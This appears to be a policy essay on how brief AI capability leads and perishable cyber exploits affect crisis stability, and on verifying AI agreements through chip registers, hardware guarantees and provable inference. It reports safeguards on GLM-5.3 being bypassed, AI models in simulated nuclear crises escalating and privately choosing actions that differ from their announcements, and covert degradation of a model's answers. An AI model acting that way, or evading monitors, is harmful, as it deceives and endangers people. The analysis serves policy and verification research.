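Other experiments suggest that the release let people with modest resources build browser exploits. Directed by Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 took about a day to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researcher in charge spent less than an hour on it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for Firefox into exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards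 in at least 64 per cent of their simulated tests.

GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, but not with the newest American models. In Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5 per cent at finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where a model also gets credit for partial progress, it scored 54.4 per cent against Mythos 5's 78.0. By the time Anthropic lost the lead it had held in April, it had a new one with Mythos 5.

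### Does withholding a model preserve the lead?

Withholding Mythos Preview does not seem to have slowed Z.ai. Its model took about as long to arrive as other open models had taken to match publicly available American ones. This is a single case, and Z.ai might have been quicker if it could have bought access. But restricting access mainly blocks distillation, and Z.ai had trained its model for cyber tasks by having it practice them. Z.ai could also have distilled other models that it could buy access to.

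Anthropic's announcement may also have helped its rivals by revealing what was possible. Anthropic could have avoided this by staying silent, but it could hardly have asked dozens of organisations to repair their software without explaining why.

Other laboratories were close behind. AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, too soon to have trained it in response. The two companies had evidently been working towards the same result separately, much as two researchers may find the same flaw. A company that withholds a model has little control over rivals who are already close to building a similar one.

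Withholding a model is more useful for giving defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which organisations with access to the best closed models can prepare before others have the same abilities without safeguards. Anthropic's partners used that time to find thousands of flaws, but most of those in open-source software still had no patch when GLM-5.3 was released.

A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. This argument is persuasive over a span of years, but it is a weaker objection to a delay of a few months, because those systems take time to secure. Z.ai's two-week delay was probably too short to achieve much, since even well-organised software makers often need longer to write a patch and get users to install it.

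### How a lead differs from an exploit

An AI laboratory can renew its lead by building a better model, whereas someone who loses an exploit has nothing left to use unless he finds another. Suppose rivals match each new ability after five months. A particular ability will almost certainly not be exclusive a year later, so its persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model is close to zero and its owner should use it at the first opportunity. But if the leader keeps advancing at the same pace, it will still be five months ahead next year, so it can wait until the stakes are high and use whatever exclusive abilities it has then.

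The American lead has lasted. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, though not always from the same company. Epoch AI thinks the main reason is computing power, which a rival cannot acquire by learning a secret. It does not expect the gap between the United States and China to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China faces export controls on advanced chips and will need time to make enough of its own. It is less certain about the longer term. A lead that depends on chips and electricity is more like an ordinary military advantage, such as a larger fleet, than a broken cipher, which stops being useful once the enemy learns of it and changes the code.

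Using a model also reveals less than using an exploit. If an agency uses a private AI model to write an exploit, the target may capture the exploit but not the model, and the agency can use the model to write another. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the model has high stealth even if each exploit it produces has very little.

Selling access to a model exposes much more of it, because rivals can collect its answers in large numbers. They still learn only gradually, and the seller can limit what each customer receives, though this loses some sales. A laboratory that depends on revenue from customers therefore has a harder choice than an intelligence agency that could keep a model to itself.

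Theft is the exception to this gradual loss. A rival who stole a model's weights would get all its capabilities at once, much as the Shadow Brokers' readers got a finished exploit. The rival would still need enough computers to run it, and the copy would fall behind as the laboratory trained new models, unless the rival could steal those too.

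## Would advantages produced by AI make crises less stable?

AI could give a state several kinds of advantage over a rival, and not all of them would tempt it to attack. The state might secretly break a widely used cipher, find new software exploits as fast as old ones expire, or have better AI for a few months. In each case, it gains by attacking only if the advantage raises its chance of winning by more than both sides' combined losses from war.

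| | Secret break of a cipher | Supply of exploits | General AI lead of a few months |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Possibly years | Often briefly for each exploit, longer for the supply | Months for each ability, longer if the leader keeps improving |
| Does use reveal it? | Reading messages does not, but acting on them may | Often, one exploit at a time | Only gradually |
| Can the holder replace it? | Probably not | Yes, while flaws remain | Yes, by building better models |
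| Could it defeat nuclear retaliation? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely within months |

### A broken cipher

A secret break of a cipher can last for years if its holder uses it as carefully as the Allies used Ultra. AI might shorten that time, because a rival with a similar model could find the same mathematical weakness and replace the cipher. But a state that had built the cipher into thousands of radios and satellites might need years to replace it, and the holder could still read old messages it had stored.

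In a conventional war, breaking a rival's ciphers could easily be valuable enough to justify an attack. But it can also make a peaceful settlement easier, as Yardley's decrypts did at the Washington Naval Conference. A government that can read its rival's instructions to its negotiators is less likely to demand too much and cause a war by mistake. It also has a reason to avoid war, since a rival under attack may change its ciphers.

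Reading a launch order does not stop anyone from carrying it out. Breaking a cipher would be more dangerous if it let the attacker forge orders, but a nuclear force can check orders against secret codes delivered on paper, which breaking the cipher would not reveal.

### A supply of exploits

A state that expects to replace its exploits has less reason to attack in a crisis just because one might soon stop working. Some exploits may last a long time anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure are slow to install patches. But a state with a steady supply of exploits will probably break into more of its rival's systems, perhaps including some connected with nuclear forces. A rival that discovers such an intrusion during a crisis may take it for the start of an attack.

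Several exploits used together might block a launch order more reliably than a single one could. In the earlier example of an order sent by five independent routes, an exploit with a 95 per cent chance of blocking each route left the order a 23 per cent chance of getting through. If the attacker had two different exploits for every route, and their failures were unrelated, that chance would fall to 1.2 per cent. With three for every route, it would be 0.06 per cent, well below the 1 per cent at which an attack began to make sense.

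But the failures would probably be related. If the target noticed one intrusion, it might disconnect everything. The attacker might have misunderstood how the whole system worked, or a submarine captain might have authority to fire without an order. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one such problem defeats all the exploits at once, the chance of retaliation cannot fall below 5 per cent, however many exploits AI finds.

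### A general lead

Rivals usually know roughly who is ahead in AI, so they can take a general lead into account when they bargain. A general lead is therefore less dangerous than a secret exploit of equal military value, which its holder cannot reveal without losing it.

A lead of a few months in AI may also have little military value at first. It could quickly improve software, planning and intelligence analysis, but better weapons would take longer because someone has to build them and train people to use them. Such a lead might still decide a close conventional war, but between nuclear powers it could justify an attack only if it let the attacker prevent retaliation.

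### The case for danger

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of an AI company. They consider what would happen if only one state had superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", superiority in weapons such as cyberweapons that could not overcome a nuclear arsenal, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let one state impose its will on all the others.

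Only a strategic monopoly would remove the protection that nuclear weapons give a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state with a small lead might gain one. The state's AI would take over AI research and produce better AI, which would speed up the research further. A rival that saw this happening might conclude it had to act before it was too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to deter each other from such attempts by threatening to sabotage them.

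*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. It quotes one of the doctrine's best-known supporters, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He means months in which AI is rapidly improving itself. The same lead would matter much less if progress continued at its usual speed, so measuring the gap between today's models cannot show whether he is right.

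Even a state far short of a monopoly could misjudge the balance of power and end up at war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Both sides might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

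In the territorial dispute used earlier, each side lost 0.05 by fighting. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 because it has a hidden exploit, and B puts its own at 0.6 because it thinks its AI is better. A then expects 0.6 from war and B expects 0.55. These add up to 1.15, so they cannot divide a territory worth 1 in a way that gives both what they expect from fighting. They could if they agreed on the odds. More generally, overconfidence rules out a settlement when the two estimates of winning add up to more than 1 plus the combined losses (1.1 in this example).

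Rendall and colleagues also worry that weaker states might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Some human teams in Schneider's wargames planned to automate launches too.

### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon, whose theory of war is the source of the bargaining condition, doubts that AI will change the basic position of nuclear powers. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, but Fearon also includes superintelligence in the term.

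He argues that a defender can threaten an attacker's cities in many ways, and that the attacker would have to defeat all of them. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's cities in advance. Most of these measures do not require advanced AI. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so even a very intelligent system could not be sure that its plan would work.

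A state that could destroy only a few of its attacker's cities would still be dangerous to invade. Fearon therefore sees no reason to panic about a rival reaching AGI first, or to consider attacking that rival. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. But he accepts that if AI seemed to threaten nuclear forces, states might build more weapons or handle them differently, which could also be dangerous.

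Fearon says that nobody can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of, and that writers free to imagine any ability can imagine endless threats with no defence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They are right that ignorance does not guarantee safety. But Fearon's argument about testing depends less on how clever the attacker is than on what the attacker can observe. An AI cannot deduce where an enemy has hidden a bomb if nothing it can observe reveals the location.

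A commentary published by LawAI similarly argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it will be dangerous whoever wins.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could still matter more than its actual capabilities. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller warns that a government might attack because it feared that a rival would soon be able to carry out a disarming strike, even if no such capability were possible. Fearon's argument would prevent this only if governments accepted it, and in a crisis they might not want to rely on a political scientist's analysis when their survival was at stake.

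There are also practical reasons to doubt that a frightened rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and that the leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They think a preventive attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

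### Would faster progress be safer?

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are unsure what their rivals have. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She would prefer fast progress that rivals can observe. She thinks AGI, once it exists, could also help governments predict how others will react to their moves and so avoid unwanted escalation.

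Some invented figures illustrate what her argument requires. Suppose uncertainty about AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious crisis each year. The total chance is then about 18 per cent over ten years and 6 per cent over three. Shortening the uncertain period from ten years to three therefore makes a crisis less likely, unless the haste raises the yearly risk above about 6.5 per cent.

Miles Brundage, another contributor, believes haste does raise the risk, because companies and governments neglect safety and security when they compete. Kreps's case also depends on rivals being able to see each other's test results and the scale of their computing. She admits that a state may prefer secrecy if openness would leave it at a disadvantage. A state whose advantage would vanish once revealed has that reason to keep it secret, so fast progress might produce a series of new secrets instead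 of a clear picture of who is ahead.

### Does a brief lead calm its holder or hurry it?

Some analysts believe that no lead in AI would last long, because spies would steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. Rendall and colleagues report this view and support it with an earlier paper by two of them. Brundage also expects rivals to stay close. He says the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work, so rivals would mainly lack the computing power to run what they stole.

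This makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the leader less inclined to attack. A government that expects to lose its advantage next year has a reason to use it this year. It also has a reason to hold back, because it might lose the advantage before it wins the war.

Suppose the lead raises A's chance of winning by 0.2, and the two sides would lose 0.1 between them by fighting, so an attack looks worthwhile. But if there is an even chance that the war will last until B catches up, making A's advantage worthless, the expected rise is only 0.1 and A no longer gains by attacking. A side with a brief lead should therefore feel pressure to attack early only if it expects to win quickly, though governments have often been wrong in expecting short wars.

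A leader that expects its lead to grow has a reason to wait, because its bargaining position will improve by next year without fighting. Its rival then has the stronger reason to act quickly.

A supply of exploits can also reduce the pressure on a state to act in one crisis and increase it in another. If the state learns that its rival has obtained an equally good model and is about to patch everything, it could soon lose all its exploits at once. After years of feeling secure, it might then have only weeks to use them.

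### Nuclear crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, including some with a deadline. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all. The models acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces.

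In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and notified only the model whose action it had changed.

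Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It was cautious without one and lost every game against the other models. The deadline raised the share of games in which it used at least tactical nuclear weapons from 17 to 100 per cent. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, the median of its most extreme moves rose from 175 to 900. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some did so again just before GPT-5.2 escalated.

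In a scenario about the fear that the other side would strike first, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning on the fifth turn, and the accident rule turned it into full nuclear war. The only other full nuclear war also came from an accident, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a large but limited nuclear campaign.

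The models sometimes described the danger well. In a first-strike game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it de-escalated. In another scenario, it recognised a similar spiral but still launched a nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere.

If the games were independent, chance would produce a contrast as sharp as GPT-5.2's only about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 probably did behave differently in the games with deadlines, but the deadlines may not have been the cause. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and the first-strike scenario had one. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the story. To do so, he would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

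The games are weaker still as evidence about governments. A model loses nothing in a nuclear war, and none of the models made even a small concession in 21 games. Real leaders do make concessions, as Soviet leaders did when they withdrew their missiles from Cuba in 1962. The models may also have repeated what they had read. In games about a rising power, they always argued for acting before the balance shifted, but in the briefing for at least one of these games they had read that the opportunity might not come again.

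A deadline also differs from a perishable advantage. The models had advance notice of the turn on which a loss would become final, but the owner of an exploit rarely knows when it will stop working. The results apply more directly if governments take advice from such models in a crisis. A model that recommends restraint in an ordinary test might recommend something very different when told that time is running out, so tests for this purpose should include deadlines.

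### Can a leader show that it will not exploit its lead?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals who feared it would use advanced AI to threaten their survival. Any reassurance has to be believable to people who expect the United States to become far more powerful. They consider costly signals, which reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives, and "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack on a rival difficult or impossible even if the government later wanted one.

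A public promise is one kind of costly signal. A government that breaks it may lose the trust of other countries and of its own voters, so it has a reason to keep its word. But the gain from a large enough lead could outweigh that loss. If an aggressive government would gain 0.4 by exploiting its lead and lose 0.1 from the damage to its reputation, it could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. Its voters might not object, since they would share in the gains.

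Intentions can also change. A rival may believe the current American government is peaceful and still worry about the next one, or about how great power would change the people who hold it. Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest admit that the most effective measures may need technology that does not yet exist.

They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it against them. Suppose a rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, and so sees one chance in eight of a threat to its survival. If it would attack at anything above one in ten, the United States only has to persuade it that the chance of hostile use is one in four, which reduces the total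 to one in 16. The United States does not have to prove that its intentions are peaceful.

A brief lead makes reassurance easier, because the leading state has to keep its promise of restraint only until the rival catches up. Reassurance is harder when the advantage is secret. A state can promise not to use a general lead that everyone knows about, but promising not to use a particular exploit reveals that it has one.

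Anthropic passed flaws found by Mythos Preview to software makers and other defenders, which was more convincing than a promise not to use them. Each patch works as a small foreclosure guarantee because it also prevents Anthropic from using the flaw against updated computers, although the company still has a model that can find more flaws.

One company's choice is a poor guide to what a state would do. A company cannot lawfully break into foreign ministries, its customers run the vulnerable software, and it gains a good reputation by helping to fix it. A government can use the same flaw to spy on an enemy or prepare for a war. It can also buy AI from companies that have no such plans. Patell and Guest cite American defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as evidence of government interest. They also report that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's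 program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Rivals who see companies this way may fear a private laboratory's model as much as a government weapon, even while the laboratory is giving its findings to defenders.

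## Does secrecy stand in the way of AI transparency and verification?

A rival that doubts a promise of restraint could ask for an inspection. But an inspection thorough enough to satisfy the rival may also reveal how to attack the inspected side. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons.

### Transparency and security

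States spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their arms, so Coe and Vaynman ask why they rarely do. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can admit inspectors. With enough inspection, each side would discover cheating in time to respond, and neither would have to trust the other.

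In this model, one state could arm and the other could monitor it. Monitoring must make cheating risky enough to deter it (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

If we leave out the discount factor, the first requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, so it is the most the agreement can offer as a reward for compliance. A side that cheats loses that reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then knows it has armed.

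Suppose S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.5. If secret arming has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least 22 per cent of attempts. The minimum rises to 46 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to 79 per cent if it is 40 per cent. Now suppose inspections good enough to detect more than half of all attempts would also show the inspector how to win a war. An agreement is then possible in the first two cases but not in the third.

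Two states can agree to limits without inspections if their own spies and satellites can detect enough cheating. Otherwise, they need inspections that detect cheating but expose little else, and if no such inspections exist, there will be no agreement. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian goods. AI is closer to cyber weapons in both respects.

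After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not investigate the office or search the palaces without learning how to reach him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

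Captured recordings support this account. In them, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that full inspections would have prevented the war. That is less certain, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to attack.

### What an AI inspector would need to see

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable, register each saved version of a model during and after training, and get approval before using a system, even internally. An inspector checking such rules might need to examine several things, each of which could expose a different secret.

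| What the inspector examines | What it could establish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power a state has | Locations and weak points, which would help an attacker choose targets |
| Training runs | Whether a developer used a forbidden method or trained a larger model than agreed | Techniques and data that rivals could copy |
| Model weights | Which model the developer has | The entire model, if someone copies them |
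| Evaluations | What the model can do | Unreleased capabilities, and any exploits the model wrote during testing |
| Internal use | Whether anyone uses the model for forbidden purposes | Undisclosed exploits, targets and intelligence methods |

The last two rows contain the most perishable secrets. An inspector can count chips without learning about any exploits. But to confirm that a state is not using AI to break into its rival's command systems, the inspector would have to read records of what the model had been doing. If those records listed flaws in software that the rival also used, the rival could fix the flaws, and the state would lose its exploits by proving that it had not misused them.

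Some secrets lose their value so quickly that inspection could wait until they do. If rivals match each new AI ability within about five months, a developer would give away little by disclosing its test results after a year. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to the results immediately, so that it could not change them later. Delayed inspection would be useless for stopping an imminent attack, but it might be acceptable for enforcing a rule about training methods. Records of exploits that still worked would have to stay secret for longer.

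### Counting chips and watching data centres

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections that revealed little. In the early 1980s they discussed banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The Americans proposed inspections at any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept these themselves. The treaty the two countries eventually signed called for less intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor, designed for a single missile factory, that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

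Counting AI chips is the simplest equivalent. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so an international body could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was in a declared data centre. This would show how much computing power a state had in those centres, but not whether it was training a chatbot or searching for exploits. It also could not rule out undeclared chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the trade-off between transparency and security.

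*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to learn what a declared data centre is doing. Passive splitters would copy the light in its network cables, and fingerprints of the traffic would go to a separate facility that checks them for compliance while keeping the contents private. A gateway device would remove hidden signals, such as information carried in the timing of messages, so that nobody could smuggle out the results of undeclared work. The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. In April 2026 the researchers had specified the system but had not built a demonstration device. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would reveal nothing about a data centre that nobody had declared.

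### Hardware-enabled guarantees

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes another proposal, which is to seal an extra processor into a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had done, or prevent it from doing certain things. A rival could then learn, without seeing the model or the data, that a training run had followed agreed safety rules, for example.

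The complete system is still a proposal, but engineers have built some of the parts, including security processors with openly published designs. Most existing security hardware protects commercial products against commercial threats, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that it would withstand an attack by a government.

Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A hidden weakness in the guarantee processor would be a perishable advantage. A state that knew of one could break the rules while its chips reported compliance, until the other side found the flaw.

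One proposal is to use two processors, one made by each bloc, that receive the same inputs. If their outputs differ, the chip locks itself. Neither bloc then needs to trust the other's processor, but both must trust the enclosure around the processors. They can avoid this if each bloc builds an enclosure and one is placed inside the other.

Factories could also produce faulty devices, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only ten were compromised, the chance would be 1 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a state training a large model in secret, which would need many compromised chips. But Aarne and Petrie say that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, so preventing theft would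 depend on other safeguards.

The guarantees would not cover chips without the extra processor. A state could make such chips secretly or stockpile them before the rules took effect. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for these violations, much as they look for secret nuclear work now.

### Proving which model answered

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that uses cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

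Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one data-centre processor could prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer could check it in about 20 seconds. Anthropic says an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

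Making the proofs still took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. Proving every reply would therefore take far too much computing, but an inspector could demand proof of a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 to 9 per cent to the computing. A developer that secretly used another model for 1 per cent of a million replies would almost certainly be caught, as long as it could not predict which replies the inspector would choose.

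FlashProve isn't ready for that use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and many real conversations are much longer. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Commercial services use faster, approximate arithmetic and usually some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An honest developer could therefore fail the check unless it changed how it ran its models. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its products.

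*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to solve this by checking random parts of the calculation that the service actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. This makes the guarantee looser, because at the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation for each reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. The results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and his full proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes.

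A proof can leak secrets. *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system without zero knowledge and estimates that such proofs would expose a closed model's weights after about 20,000 replies. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

An evaluator would mainly benefit from knowing that the model a company serves is the one he tested. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, considered verifying this technically feasible and commercially useful. But a model with the same weights can still behave differently once it is served. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* says that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had a separate classifier that looked for people using the model to develop competing frontier models, and could make the model's answers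 worse without notice. An evaluator whose questions never triggered the classifier would miss this.

A bigger problem for a rival government would be that FlashProve proves where a reply came from only to someone who has the reply. It can't reveal a stronger model that a state keeps to itself, which is the one a rival would most want to know about. Proofs of how a developer trained a model might help, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge version for large language models. But these proofs would also cover only the training runs that a developer chose to prove.

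### What the arrangements of 2026 let outsiders see

In September 2026, companies and governments announced arrangements that depend on people and promises instead of new technology. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

Embedded evaluators could see what evaluators using remote methods cannot, including unreleased models, test results and how the company uses its models internally. How much they see, and how much they may tell the public, will depend on their terms of access. They would also learn some of the company secrets most likely to lose their value if revealed, so foreign spies would have good reason to target them.

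Coe and Vaynman point out that a third-party inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. In practice, both sides must believe that the inspector is honest and that nobody has infiltrated his team. Evaluators invited by an American company might satisfy American regulators, but the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on them, especially after what happened to the inspectors in Iraq.

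On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own procedures, which is valuable, but can do so without telling outsiders what the company's models can do. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked an audit could limit it or withdraw.

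According to Axios, the United States and China agreed that month to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for instance, an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders. But each government would decide what to report, and the other would have to take its word for it.

None of these arrangements yet includes proofs like FlashProve's. In an announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For now, they could do this only for models that a company openly serves.

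### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Some analysts think states fail to agree for more basic reasons than secrecy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce one. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order that the United States is trying to preserve.

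Coe and Vaynman have a good answer to Trachtenberg. In their model, the two states already want different things, and an agreement can still work because neither would gain by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

The missile treaty also supports the opposing view. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided that their generals were trying to hide waste and incompetence rather than real military secrets, even though the secrets themselves had changed little. Leaders who want an agreement may be more willing to decide that inspection is safe, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of political will.

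Commercial interest is a more serious problem for applying the theory to AI. A state that gives up a missile saves money, but one that gives up an AI model also loses a commercial product. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify this as a general dilemma for agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of restricting civilian activity.

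In the earlier example, where secret arming had a 30 per cent chance of success, monitoring had to detect 46 per cent of attempts. If lost business reduced the savings from the agreement, S, from 4 to 3, monitoring would have to detect 76 per cent. If S fell below 2.5, even perfect monitoring would not be enough. Commercial interest could then prevent an agreement between two states that had no secrets. This applies mainly to agreements that limit what developers may build. Developers would lose much less business if an agreement only required them to report their work, though they would still worry about competitors learning their methods.

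Immature technology is an obstacle now, since most of the methods above are designs or early prototypes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* attributes slow progress partly to a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision, and more money and time should help with both. But secrecy is why the technology has to be so elaborate. If a developer had nothing to hide, inspectors could read its records and test its models.

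Secrecy is a weaker excuse for companies dealing with their own government. Officials and evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements, and a legislature can require access, as governments already require it of banks and drug makers. A company may still fear leaks, but its reluctance to share information probably owes more to cost, competition and the risk of bad publicity.

Secrecy probably prevents the United States and China from inspecting each other's use of AI for espionage and war. It explains less well why they have not agreed to something simpler, such as a register of advanced chips, which would expose no exploits and few technical secrets. So far, the two governments have agreed only to talk and to report incidents. They may think a chip register would reveal too little to be useful, or would help an enemy find their data centres. But each also hopes to gain from having more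 computing power than the other, and better inspection technology would not change that.
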